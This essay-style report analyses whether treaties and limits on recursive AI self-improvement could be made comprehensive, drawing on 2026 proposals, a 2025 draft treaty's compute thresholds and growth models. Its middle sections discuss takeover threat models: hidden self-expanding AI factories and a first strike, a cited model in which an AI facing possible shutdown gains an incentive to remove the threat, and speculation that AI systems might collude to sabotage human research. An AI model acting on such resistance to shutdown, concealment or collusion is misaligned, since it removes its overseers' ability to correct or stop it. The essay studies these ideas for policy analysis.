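# Can restrictions on recursive AI self-improvement be made comprehensive?

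## What a limit on AI self-improvement would restrict

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the process in which AI systems do the research and engineering that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. The idea dates to the 1960s and was speculative for most of that time. Conitzer (2026) writes in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that this changed only recently, as AI systems became able to program, do mathematics and work coherently over long periods, and that AI companies are now starting to pursue RSI. In 2026 several groups responded with proposals to slow AI development as a whole or to limit RSI in particular. A draft treaty from 2025 goes further and would stop the advance of general AI, for decades if necessary.

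Work on AI self-improvement consists largely of writing code and running it on specialised chips, so a company or government could try to evade any limit by working in a hidden data centre, in a country outside the agreement or, some day, on computers in orbit. How serious this problem is depends partly on what the limit forbids, and proposals differ considerably on that.

### Degrees of self-improvement

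Recursive self-improvement comes in degrees. At the low end, AI assists a human researcher, who decides what to try and has the system write the code or analyse the results. Further along, AI leads under supervision, planning and running the experiments while a person sets the problem and checks the outcome. At the far end, the system chooses its own research questions and designs its own successor without human involvement.

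Writers use the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) for all of this. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* applies it to any AI system that helps to build a better version of itself, while The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reserves it for a system that develops its successor without any human intervention. This causes confusion. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says that RSI is starting to happen across the industry. A month later, *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), said that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. Both statements can be true, because Amodei is referring to the whole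 range of systems and the RAND researchers are describing only the most autonomous ones.

Recursive self-improvement might cause an intelligence explosion, which is a very fast growth in AI capability. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes the 1965 passage in which the mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea. Good reasoned that a machine better than any human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it would design still better ones and leave human intelligence far behind.

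Research tends to get harder as the easy discoveries run out, which this argument does not account for. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each round of research makes the AI researchers 30% more productive, but the next round takes 20% more work. Each round then takes about 8% less time than the one before, and progress becomes explosive. With the two numbers swapped, each round takes about 8% longer, and progress continues but does not explode. Nobody has settled whether productivity would grow faster than the difficulty of research. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss a model of this question in a July 2026 note for METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Naam estimates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger than current data suggest to sustain itself, though he acknowledges that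 forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may be doing the same.

Someone can support a limit on recursive self-improvement without expecting an intelligence explosion. Sarma and colleagues worry that capabilities could grow faster than institutions can absorb them, and a long, steady speed-up would be enough to cause that.

### Where automated AI research stands

Most of the published figures come from Anthropic. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its production systems, up from low single digits before February 2025, according to company data summarised by Business Standard. Engineers were merging about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In an internal survey of 130 employees, the typical respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with AI as without it. Anthropic cautions that such figures probably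 overstate the gain, because the amount of code does not reflect its quality.

The company has also described a case of AI leading research under supervision. Its researchers gave AI agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had made modest progress on it in about a week. The agents worked for over 800 cumulative hours and came close to solving it. OpenAI says it is making strong progress toward an AI researcher model by March 2028.

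METR tried to measure directly how fast AI itself is improving and published its results on 5 November 2026. Its staff spent about 11 weeks reviewing internal data at Anthropic and interviewing employees, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. They tracked the company's models on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025 the scores had grown at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, The Indian Express reports. The METR researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. (Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, run or experiment on AI systems.) They attributed most of the acceleration to AI, and Salvaggio gives their estimate of its share as 80%, "with substantial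 uncertainty". If these estimates are right, AI's contribution alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate, somewhat less than double.

That is more than specialists had expected. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not foreseen a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

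However, this result should be discounted somewhat because it covers one company, about one year, and "well-specified tasks", which are easier to score than open-ended research. It also rests on unreleased models. Thezvi concedes that someone who looked only at the public models could argue that, apart from a single jump, the rate had not changed. Outsiders cannot check the estimate because Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR found most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the redactions by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster. Employees with access to the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, but this figure comes from interviews and informal Slack polls. In May,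 METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and framing, and because it is difficult to get calibrated answers to such questions.

People still direct the work. McCandlish reads METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Anthropic disclosed in its share-offering filing that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, as quoted in Hyperdimensional's newsletter post *Iron Makes Iron*. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, the company had not identified any current model as past the threshold and did not expect to be able to use Claude safely for fully autonomous design of its successors. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who had read both her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, thought the company had already crossed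 the threshold.

### What the 2026 proposals would limit

Amodei's September essay gives RSI as one of two reasons to slow AI development. He writes that developers must pursue RSI "very carefully, if at all", but he proposes no specific limit on it. His plan begins with embedded evaluators, outside experts with employee-like access who would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would attempt to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He says that pacing development does not mean halting model training or technical progress. The essay links to "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter by AI company employees.

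So far the plan commits only Anthropic, and only to the embedded evaluators. OpenAI, which has itself called for international standards, supported the essay, as did Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and President Trump disagreed with it. Anthropic may not go much further by itself. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi finds no willingness in the company's share-offering documents to go beyond embedded evaluators unless the whole industry does. Thezvi also finds a business plan that depends on recursive self-improvement, and a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve it. This is a critic's reading of a long legal document, but it fits the usual competitive incentives, since a company that slows down alone loses its position while its rivals carry on.

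Governments entered the discussion on 21 September with *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published with 21 other leaders. They came from twenty countries and the European Commission, but none came from the United States, China, Britain or France. The leaders asked companies for safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN member states to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. The text is not binding and does not mention RSI. Testing before release would also miss much of the activity at issue, because Anthropic has not released the models that speed up its research.

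Three days later, a group of civil-society organisations published the only text in this series that asks governments to limit RSI itself. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), written with the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA and The Future Society, urges a limit until developers can carry out RSI safely. Its signatories object that companies now set, measure and judge their own limits. They want governments to turn those limits into a common threshold that independent bodies verify, with an authority that can enforce it, auditors who choose the scope of their own tests, and mechanisms for shutting systems down in a crisis. They leave the level of the threshold to negotiation. They also want the rules to cover systems that a company uses only internally, which pre-release testing misses. When the statement was published, more than 27 heads of state and government had signed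 the leaders' call.

### Where the line would run

An inspector could not apply the instruction "limit RSI" as it stands, because every frontier developer already uses AI to build AI. The Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit, has set up a programme on the problem. *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Jackson, the institute's director for AI security research, asks how to tell routine AI development from true RSI and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. These questions have no agreed answer yet. The institute's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* reports broad agreement that systems capable of RSI need a new kind of oversight, but no consensus on what it should look like.

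A limit could draw the line between weak and strong recursion, a distinction made in Hyperdimensional, whose author works at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity. Weak recursion means that a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself, as when smiths use iron tools to make more iron or programmers use software to write software. Strong recursion means that a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor autonomously, which as far as anyone knows has never happened. The author wants laws that keep humans in practical control of AI development everywhere, but opposes any ban on weak recursion. Such a ban would sacrifice advances in medicine and materials. It would also remove tools that safety work depends on, since developers use AI to monitor other AI systems and to find weaknesses in their own security.

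The distinction between weak and strong recursion is clear in principle but would be hard to enforce, and a limit on strong recursion alone may miss much of what worries people. The author accepts that weak recursion could bring faster gains over the next year or so than any seen yet. The acceleration that METR measured took place with humans in charge, so such a limit would not have affected it. Weak recursion can also turn into strong recursion gradually, as humans contribute less. A company could keep an employee to approve each experiment while AI systems chose all of them. To tell real control from a formality, an inspector would need to know such things as how much of the research AI systems carry out, how much compute goes to experiments they direct, and how many improvements come from their ideas. Sarma and colleagues looked for this information and found that no systematic reporting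 of it exists.

### The draft agreement of 2025

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most detailed scheme, which avoids this difficulty by restricting the research regardless of who does it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long argued that advanced AI could destroy humanity. They want to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until researchers know how to align it, or make it reliably pursue the goals that people intend. RSI matters to them because AI systems that automated AI research might produce superintelligence within months or a few years, so they want AI development to stop before such systems exist.

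Under the proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states and be the first members of its executive council. Most frontier AI development happens in these two countries, and they are expected to have enough influence to bring in nearly all other states. Neither would have to trust the other, because each could run its own checks.

The scheme's central restriction is a pair of thresholds on the size of a training run, measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations the computers perform. Developers could train freely below 10²² FLOP, would need approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴, and could not train at all above 10²⁴. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so training either again would be illegal, although people could keep using existing AI systems. The proposal's argument for such a low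 ceiling is that nobody knows at what scale dangerous capabilities appear, and that setting the ceiling too high would be much worse than setting it too low. The coalition could move the thresholds later.

A rule about training runs has little effect if nobody can detect them, so the draft also restricts hardware. No one could keep more than 16 H100 equivalents together outside monitored facilities. An H100 equivalent is hardware with the same performance as one H100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors and intelligence agencies would look for larger stocks. States that did not join would face export controls, sanctions and, as a last resort, active disruption.

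The paper also proposes a separate limit on research, which it calls controversial and normally a bad idea. The reason for including it is that AI becomes more capable through algorithmic progress as well as through more compute. Algorithmic progress means better methods that reach the same capability with less compute. The paper uses an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given capability has fallen by a factor of three each year, so a fixed ceiling on FLOP would permit increasingly capable models over time. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the required operations by a factor of about 7.2 by itself, and a method outside current deep learning might need far less compute than anything in use now.

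States would prohibit research that advances toward superintelligence or would undermine verification, with exceptions for narrow applications such as self-driving cars. By the paper's estimate, only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the prohibited research. In monitored training runs, inspectors would allow only approved methods and would treat a new method as evidence that someone had broken the research ban.

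Because the research ban covers human and AI researchers alike, nobody has to decide where assistance ends and autonomy begins, but it prohibits much more than a limit on RSI alone would. The draft's controls are designed around training, whereas an AI system doing research is already trained and is running, which engineers call inference. This weakness has grown since 2025. The authors acknowledge that once someone has trained AI that can substantially automate AI development, governments would have to control inference as well, by more invasive means. METR's findings suggest that this point is near, if Anthropic has not already reached it. The research ban would still formally apply, but its enforcement would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers, which suit people better than software.

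### Four senses of "comprehensive"

A limit could be comprehensive if it covered every activity by which AI improves AI. These activities include training, research on algorithms, and now the use of finished models as researchers. The MIRI draft is strict about training and algorithms but weaker on inference. Amodei's plan would regulate the speed of all this work without forbidding any of it.

A limit could also cover every state, company and private group that might do the work. Scher and colleagues write that a halt "must extend to all countries" to be effective. The two countries where most frontier development happens have not joined the leaders' call, so present diplomacy is far from achieving this.

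Covering every place is a separate requirement from getting every government to sign. A government that has signed can still hide a site on its own territory, and a company from a member state can put its computers in another country or in orbit.

Last, a limit could hold for as long as it is needed. The proposals differ most on this point. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the danger. The civil-society signatories want the limit to last until RSI is safe and give no date. Scher and colleagues plan for a halt that could last decades. It might end once alignment research had a years-long record of success and the world had strong controls on misuse. They admit that the agreement may not survive that long, in which case leaders may have to weigh the risk that a covert project builds superintelligence despite the agreement against the risk of abandoning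 it and building superintelligence themselves.

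## The argument that one unmonitored place is enough

Most rules are still useful when some people break them. Speed limits, for example, make roads safer even though many drivers exceed them. A limit on recursive self-improvement would have less room for violations if a single successful violator could go on to overpower everyone else. Seth Herd, who works on AI alignment, argues something like this in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024). He published the essay on the forum LessWrong and asked readers to persuade him that he was wrong, which many tried to do.

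### Herd's premises

Herd starts from an optimistic assumption. Researchers have built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can, and have aligned it well enough that it does what its holder tells it. He then argues as follows:

1. AGI that follows orders spreads to more and more holders.
2. These systems become able to improve themselves without human help.
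3. A holder can order such a system to hide, build factories that build more factories, and use their output to become more intelligent and invent new weapons.
4. If others watch for hidden factories, the system can build underground, and if that is not enough, it can build as far from Earth as necessary.
5. Whoever does this first probably wins.

If all of this holds, someone will eventually give the order, and Herd expects that person to have few scruples. Humanity could then go extinct or end up under a permanent dictatorship.

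Herd expects the first AGIs to follow orders because the people who run AI projects like power and prefer their own values to those of humanity as a whole. He also thinks that such an AI is easier to build than one that pursues everyone's good. Whoever controls the first AGI could in theory stop the spread with a "pivotal act", a single action large enough to keep anyone else from building dangerous AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, gives the example of burning all the world's AI chips. Herd doubts that the first AGI's controllers would take such a step. If AI improves gradually, the first AGI will have only conventional means, such as hacking rival projects and then monitoring the world for new ones. This could fail or start a nuclear war, and the people in charge may not dare to try it.

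The essay describes a world without a treaty, but most of it would also apply under one. A violator would need only one hidden site. If Herd is right about what could happen there, inspectors who watched 99% of the world's computers could still lose to someone using the rest.

### A game with no second round

Herd compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. When the game repeats, players can often keep cooperating, because a player who defects can expect punishment in a later round. Herd treats the game as a single round because a first strike with AGI might leave nobody able to punish it.

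The risk of a strike grows with the number of holders. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each holder has a 1% chance of striking in any given year, independently of the others. The chance of a year without a strike is about 91% with nine holders, the number of states that have nuclear weapons, and about 37% with a hundred. Herd takes limited comfort from humanity's survival of nuclear weapons so far, because only nine states have them.

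One commenter doubted that one-shot prisoner's dilemmas occur in the real world, because countries deal with each other continuously. The commenter added that everyone who wants to survive has a reason to unite against an aggressor, so more players might make an attack less attractive. Herd agreed that nuclear deterrence might grow stronger with more participants, and said he had not considered that a form of mutually assured destruction might work for AGI too. But he thought that a holder whose AGI could improve itself and run its own factories would no longer need allies, and could be fairly sure of surviving the attack.

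*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) reaches a similar result for an AI and the humans who might shut it down. In its model, an AI with a discount factor of 0.99 that faces a 1% chance of shutdown at each time step has a strong incentive to remove the threat, because the threat roughly halves the value of its future. Each step counts 1% less than the one before, so an endless stream of one unit per step is worth 100 units today, but only about 50 with the risk of shutdown. Cooperation is stable in the model only if the AI would lose by fighting. A holder who feared that somebody else might strike first would face much the same calculation.

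The design of a treaty depends on whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state would defect even if it knew that everyone else was complying, so a treaty would need both inspections and penalties that made violation unprofitable. The law professor Peter Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, suggests that the race to build AI may instead be a stag hunt, a game in which each player prefers to cooperate as long as the others do. Governments that expected superintelligence to kill them too would be in a stag hunt, and reliable inspections would do much to sustain cooperation. Herd's assumption that alignment works makes defection tempting, because the violator expects to benefit from the result.

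Two days after posting, Herd added that the danger now seemed so obvious that the first groups with AGI would probably attempt a pivotal act after all, despite the risk. This weakens his premise that AGI would spread. He found none of the readers' suggestions workable. He thought humanity could survive a handful of superintelligent systems controlled by a few governments, though not indefinitely. He hopes the first people to talk with a superhuman AGI will recognise the danger, declare a worldwide moratorium, promise to share the benefits and use their AGI to enforce the moratorium with minimal force. They would then have the AGI help them build an AI that reliably cares about humanity, and hand control to that AI. In a comment, he imagined the enforcement involving sabotage of foreign projects and possibly false-flag operations and assassinations.

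So Herd thinks a limit is possible but would need an enforcer who already has the most powerful AI. None of the 2026 proposals provides for one.

### When defence would not be enough

Herd cites two writers who reached similar conclusions through different arguments. Eli Tyre, in *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, asks when people would have to prevent a hostile AI from being created because defending against it later would fail. He thinks they would have to if some method of attack favours either the attacker or the more intelligent side, and someone could develop that method cheaply or quietly.

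A method favours the more intelligent side when a small edge in intelligence makes up for a large shortage of resources. Tyre asks, for example, whether a company with a smarter AI system would make faster progress in AI research than a competitor with ten times the compute, but he does not answer the question. The answer matters a great deal here because a covert project would almost always have less hardware than the states looking for it.

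A ban on a weapon is more likely to work if the weapon is hard to make. There is little defence against a nuclear missile except the threat of retaliation, but nuclear weapons require scarce uranium and complicated development, which has helped the world restrict them to about nine states. Tyre contrasts this with a thought experiment from Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, in which anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by passing a current through metal between two sheets of glass. A ban would have very little chance of working in that world.

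Tyre thinks that advanced AI would probably meet his conditions, because an attacker can choose where to fight and defenders therefore have to be stronger everywhere. Even if the defenders were safe at first, the next generation of AI could invent new weapons within months. One reader objected that few weapons in history have favoured the attacker so strongly. Russia could choose among many ways to attack Ukraine but could not crush it, and German submarines severely disrupted Allied shipping in the First World War without winning the war. Tyre was unsure what to make of this, but suggested that aggressors usually want to take what their victims own, not annihilate them, and that very one-sided conflicts rarely last long enough for people to remember them.

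His argument for acting first also assumes that humanity cannot enforce a ban on AGI. He says that if humanity could enforce one, it should do that instead. His conclusion is therefore not evidence that a ban would fail.

The other writer is Steve Byrnes, in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* As Herd summarises it, Byrnes is mainly concerned that misaligned AGI will attack soon, before society has strengthened its defences, above all by triggering a full nuclear exchange. Herd thinks a person is more likely to order such an attack, because he expects AI to follow instructions and the first people who control it to avoid an apocalypse. Treaty inspectors would mainly need to stop violators with bad intentions if Herd is right, but if AI can attack on its own, careless violators with good intentions are just as dangerous and probably more common.

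### Whether AGI would spread and improve itself

AI companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, but this would not restrain a covert project for long. A commenter on Herd's essay pointed out that people who have a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it behaves) can easily remove this training with little loss of ability. A covert project would have the weights of its own model, so it could do this.

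It is less certain that AGI would spread. In *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* (2025), Herd himself argues that governments will want to control AGI once they see it as a route to power. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together to slow the spread of nuclear weapons despite their rivalry. The United States and China could do the same for AGI, sharing the wealth with countries that cooperate and using surveillance and hacking against those that do not. He warns that this would be harder if AGI needs little compute, and that the arrangement would concentrate power in a few hands.

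Another commenter thought that a pause of several decades would require controlling only the factories that make advanced chips. New chips could be built to stop working without a regular supply of one-time digital certificates, so there would be little point in seizing them. Herd doubted that such locks would hold against a skilled state that had the chips. He also thought the world probably already had enough computing power for AGI once researchers found better algorithms.

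A treaty that limited AGI to a few holders would reduce the number of people who could give the order, but it would not refute the argument, because a violator might build the first AGI in secret.

Herd has in mind self-improvement with no humans in the loop, which is roughly what Hyperdimensional calls strong recursion. One reader expected this to come at least two or three years after human-level AI. Early systems might do research and help plan training runs, but they would still need either a large cluster of chips, which is hard to keep secret, or extremely precise manufacturing to make their own. The reader added that the world's best neurosurgeons could not make a person more intelligent even if they could edit single neurons. Herd agreed that his scenario has to wait for robots with roughly human abilities, which he expected within ten years. Someone else suggested that an AI might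 shorten the wait by doing decades of theoretical research in months and discovering ways of learning that need no separate training runs. The first reader objected that researchers often cannot tell what a new model will do until they have trained it, but then acknowledged having misread the suggestion, which was about theoretical research in general.

If there is such a delay, it would help inspectors, because while it lasted a violator would depend on a large stock of chips, which inspectors can look for.

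### Whether a hidden project could catch up

A sceptical commenter told Herd that a covert project would begin with far fewer resources than its opponents. Herd answered that hidden factories that build more factories would grow exponentially. The commenter replied that the defenders could grow exponentially too, so the balance need not change. Herd said this helped him see his real concern, that the worst actors will start first because decent people would be reluctant to turn the Moon, let alone the Earth, into a military-industrial complex.

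The commenter is right that a project with a thousandth of the world's resources will always have a thousandth if everyone grows at the same rate. But if its resources doubled every six months while everyone else's doubled every two years, it would catch up in six to seven years.

These rates are invented, but under any limit, states that comply would be choosing the slower path, which would give a violator the growth advantage that Herd's argument needs. But six years is a long time to hide a rapidly growing industry. Herd does not estimate how fast the factories would grow, or what it would take to build them far from Earth.

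### Whether the leader would win

Even a project that caught up might not be able to defeat everyone else. Herd thinks physics favours the attacker, because releasing a great deal of energy is much easier than building something that can withstand it. Some of his examples are far-fetched, such as making the Sun explode, which nobody knows how to do. He acknowledges that the real balance between attack and defence is unknown.

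Barten and Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, propose several layers of defence, such as better cybersecurity, protection against engineered diseases and close monitoring of AI, so that one layer might stop what another misses. This could still fail if an attacker could take over by winning in a single area. Defenders also have to obey the law, whereas an attacker can steal money, hack servers and manipulate people. A police force can act only on its own territory and after a crime, and an army that acts abroad may start a war. But defenders have more money and staff, as well as public trust and help from the authorities. Barten and Martin conclude that the balance between attack and defence is uncertain, and they offer no data or quantitative model that could settle it.

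Nuclear weapons are one reason to doubt that a lead would be decisive. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that the first nuclear-armed country to develop AGI could disable everyone else's arsenals and then dictate terms to the world. A commentary from LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, accepts that this is possible but doubts it. Nuclear weapons are a primitive technology, and the first ones contained no computing equipment, so even very capable AI might struggle to interfere with them. If arsenals survived, a violator would still have to fear retaliation. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers, leaves open whether AGI would change the nuclear balance or mainly give more people the means of mass destruction. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that AI could both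 upset the balance of power between states and make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe.

### If a first strike wins, prevention should work too

The first objection under Herd's essay was that two of his claims conflict. He says that stopping others from building AGI would be difficult, but also that whoever attacks first wins. An attacker who won could stop everyone else from building AGI, so the attack would itself be a pivotal act. If no one can stop new projects, the attacker's victory wouldn't be permanent.

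Herd agreed that the same capabilities would serve both purposes. But he replied that decent people will tend to put off an act that is difficult and bloody, even if it would succeed. Someone with selfish plans for the future would find it much easier to order a secret robot army or provoke a nuclear war, so the worst actor would tend to move first.

This reply shifts the argument from technology to character, and history gives it some support. A commenter recalled that the United States did not attack the Soviet atomic project before it produced a bomb, although an attack might have preserved American dominance. AI companies also have legal reasons for restraint, since a pivotal act would involve breaking into other people's computers and destroying their property. *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the case for forcibly shutting down rival projects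 is flawed and that this aim harms the institutions that adopt it.

A treaty could reduce the problem Herd describes. Governments that agreed in advance how to respond to a violation would not need to rule the world or rely on one decent leader's willingness to act alone. Another reader noted that people use "pivotal act" both for taking permanent control and for preventing anyone else from taking it, which may be much easier. But even an overwhelming force cannot destroy a site it cannot find, so the objection has much less weight if a violator can hide.

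### Whether an AI would agree to improve itself

Salib doubts that capable AI systems would improve themselves. The usual view is that they would, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. Salib replies that the standard reasons for humans to fear more capable AI apply equally to an AI about to build its successor. The successor might have different goals, compete for the same resources and destroy its creator to protect itself. When he writes that an AI would "fear" this, he means only that a system with goals would act as if it did.

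Giving the successor the same programmed objective would not solve the problem, since AI systems often learn something slightly different from what their training rewards. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which required a key. There were always more chests than keys during training, and the AI learned to collect every key. When the researchers put it in an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key. Goals learned this way are scattered across billions of parameters that nobody can interpret, so an AI could not simply transfer them to a successor that it trained. It could make exact copies of itself, but a copy that wanted to maximise its own output would be a rival. Switching to faster hardware would be safer for the AI, but it might have to build a chip factory to do so, which people would be more likely to notice.

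Salib argues that an AI's behaviour depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: recognising this danger, improving itself and aligning a successor. He considers all six possible orders. For example, an AI that learned to align successors before it could improve itself would have no reason to wait. He thinks AI will most likely recognise the danger first and solve alignment last, because most people can understand the risk, only a few can advance AI research and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress would level off at about human ability, at least if the AI systems could decide. They might even work together to sabotage human research, perhaps showing each other their code to prove that they would keep their promises.

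A treaty could not rely on AI systems declining to improve themselves, because people can order them to do the work. Salib concedes that humans might push AI to superhuman levels themselves, and he warns about narrow research tools with no awareness of their own goals. Developers have already put AI to work on its successors, as Anthropic has with Claude. An AI whose main goal was to follow orders, as Herd assumes, would also have less reason to refuse. Its holder might hesitate because the next system might not obey, but could take that risk if they feared an attack. Even if 99 out of 100 systems declined to improve themselves, the hundredth could still do everything that Herd describes.

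### What the argument depends on

Whether one unmonitored place is enough depends on how fast an AI project can grow from a small base, whether it can stay hidden while it grows, and whether its lead would ever become decisive, meaning that the rest of the world could no longer stop it. All three have to favour the violator. If a project grows quickly but in plain sight, others have a chance to shut it down while it is still weak. A hidden project that grows slowly may never matter.

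The violator succeeds only by reaching a decisive lead before anyone finds the site and acts, so a faster project doesn't need to stay hidden as long. If reaching that lead took ten years and inspectors usually found such sites within three, a regime could tolerate missing a few places for a while. If it took six months, almost any gap in monitoring would be too large.

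## How little computing power a violator needs

An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second at the precision that developers commonly use for training. Chips spend part of a training run waiting for data, so a reasonable figure for useful work is 400 trillion operations a second, or 4 × 10¹⁴. The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take, at that rate per chip, to reach the MIRI draft's thresholds for monitoring (10²² FLOP) and prohibition (10²⁴ FLOP), and its separate limit on further training of an existing model (10²³ FLOP).

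| Hardware | 10²² FLOP | 10²³ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 18 days | 6 months | 5 years |
| 100 H100s | 3 days | 29 days | 9.5 months |
| 1,000 H100s | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 chips would take only 7.3 days to reach 10²² and two years to reach 10²⁴. They assume a less precise number format, which doubles the speed, and chips that do useful work half the time, which they call realistic but optimistic. On either calculation, a violator with 16 chips could easily pass the lowest limit but would need years to reach the highest.

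Each state would have 120 days to submit a register of all clusters above the draft's limit of 16 H100s, and would update it every 90 days. The register would give the location, type and number of the chips, and their serial numbers where available. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, connected by fast links, or working together over any network. A building could therefore hold two eight-chip H100 servers without registration, but not three. Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because very few individuals own that many chips, and partly because a lower limit would be harder to enforce. They think the limit might still have to be lowered to eight.

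A violator could start from an existing model. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had published the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using these models, so they propose limiting further training instead.

### A model of research by AI

The times in the table assume today's training methods, but a violator whose AI could do research would also be improving those methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) and *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) both model this kind of improvement by building on the standard equations economists use for innovation in general.

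Let A be the level of software, meaning how much a project can achieve with a given amount of computing, and let C be its compute. If AI does all the research, the size of the research staff is the number of copies that the hardware can run. Better software makes each copy cheaper to run, so the staff is proportional to A × C. The speed of progress then depends on two more numbers:

- λ (lambda) measures the return on extra research effort. If λ is 1, doubling the staff doubles the speed. If λ is 0.5, doubling the staff adds only about 41%, because researchers who work in parallel duplicate some of each other's work.
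- β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find as the software improves.

With k as a constant, the relative growth rate of the software is

growth rate of A = k × (A × C)^λ × A^(−β) = k × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, each improvement adds more to research effort than to the difficulty of the next improvement, so growth accelerates. If β is larger, growth slows. If they are equal, the software improves at a constant percentage rate.

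The formula also shows how much more slowly a small site would progress. Compute enters only through C^λ, so the time needed to improve software by a given multiple is proportional to 1/C^λ. Where a large laboratory would take a year to make its software ten times better, a site that started from the same software with 1% of the compute would take ten years if λ is 0.5 and a hundred years if λ is 1. A site with 16 chips would take about 79 or 6,250 times as long, respectively, as a laboratory with 100,000. These ratios are the same whether growth is steady or explosive.

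A low λ therefore helps the violator compete with the large laboratory, which loses much of its advantage to duplicated work. But for any given β, a low λ also makes accelerating growth, and therefore an intelligence explosion, less likely.

Nobody knows λ precisely. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the ratio of λ to β, which on a steady path equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. They put both growth rates at about threefold a year, so the ratio is about 1, at the border between slowing down and accelerating. They stress that this is a rough calibration, and λ can't be determined from the ratio alone. λ and β could both be 0.3 or both be 0.9, and a small site would be far worse off if they were 0.9.

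AI does not yet do all the research, so Cunningham and colleagues also calculate what acceleration would require now. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index and calculate that progress would keep accelerating without more people or hardware if each extra point made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that each point has added about 9% since coding agents came into use, and they think this figure has been rising. They published this before METR reported the faster progress at Anthropic.

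In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) illustrated the return on self-improvement with the first nuclear reactor, started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in the reactor led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It doubled that slowly only because a small share of the neutrons came out after a delay. Without the delay, the same multiplication would have doubled the reaction every tenth of a second. The example suggests that the time each round of self-improvement takes can matter as much as the return on it, though Yudkowsky did not mean that intelligence behaves like uranium.

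### What the model leaves out

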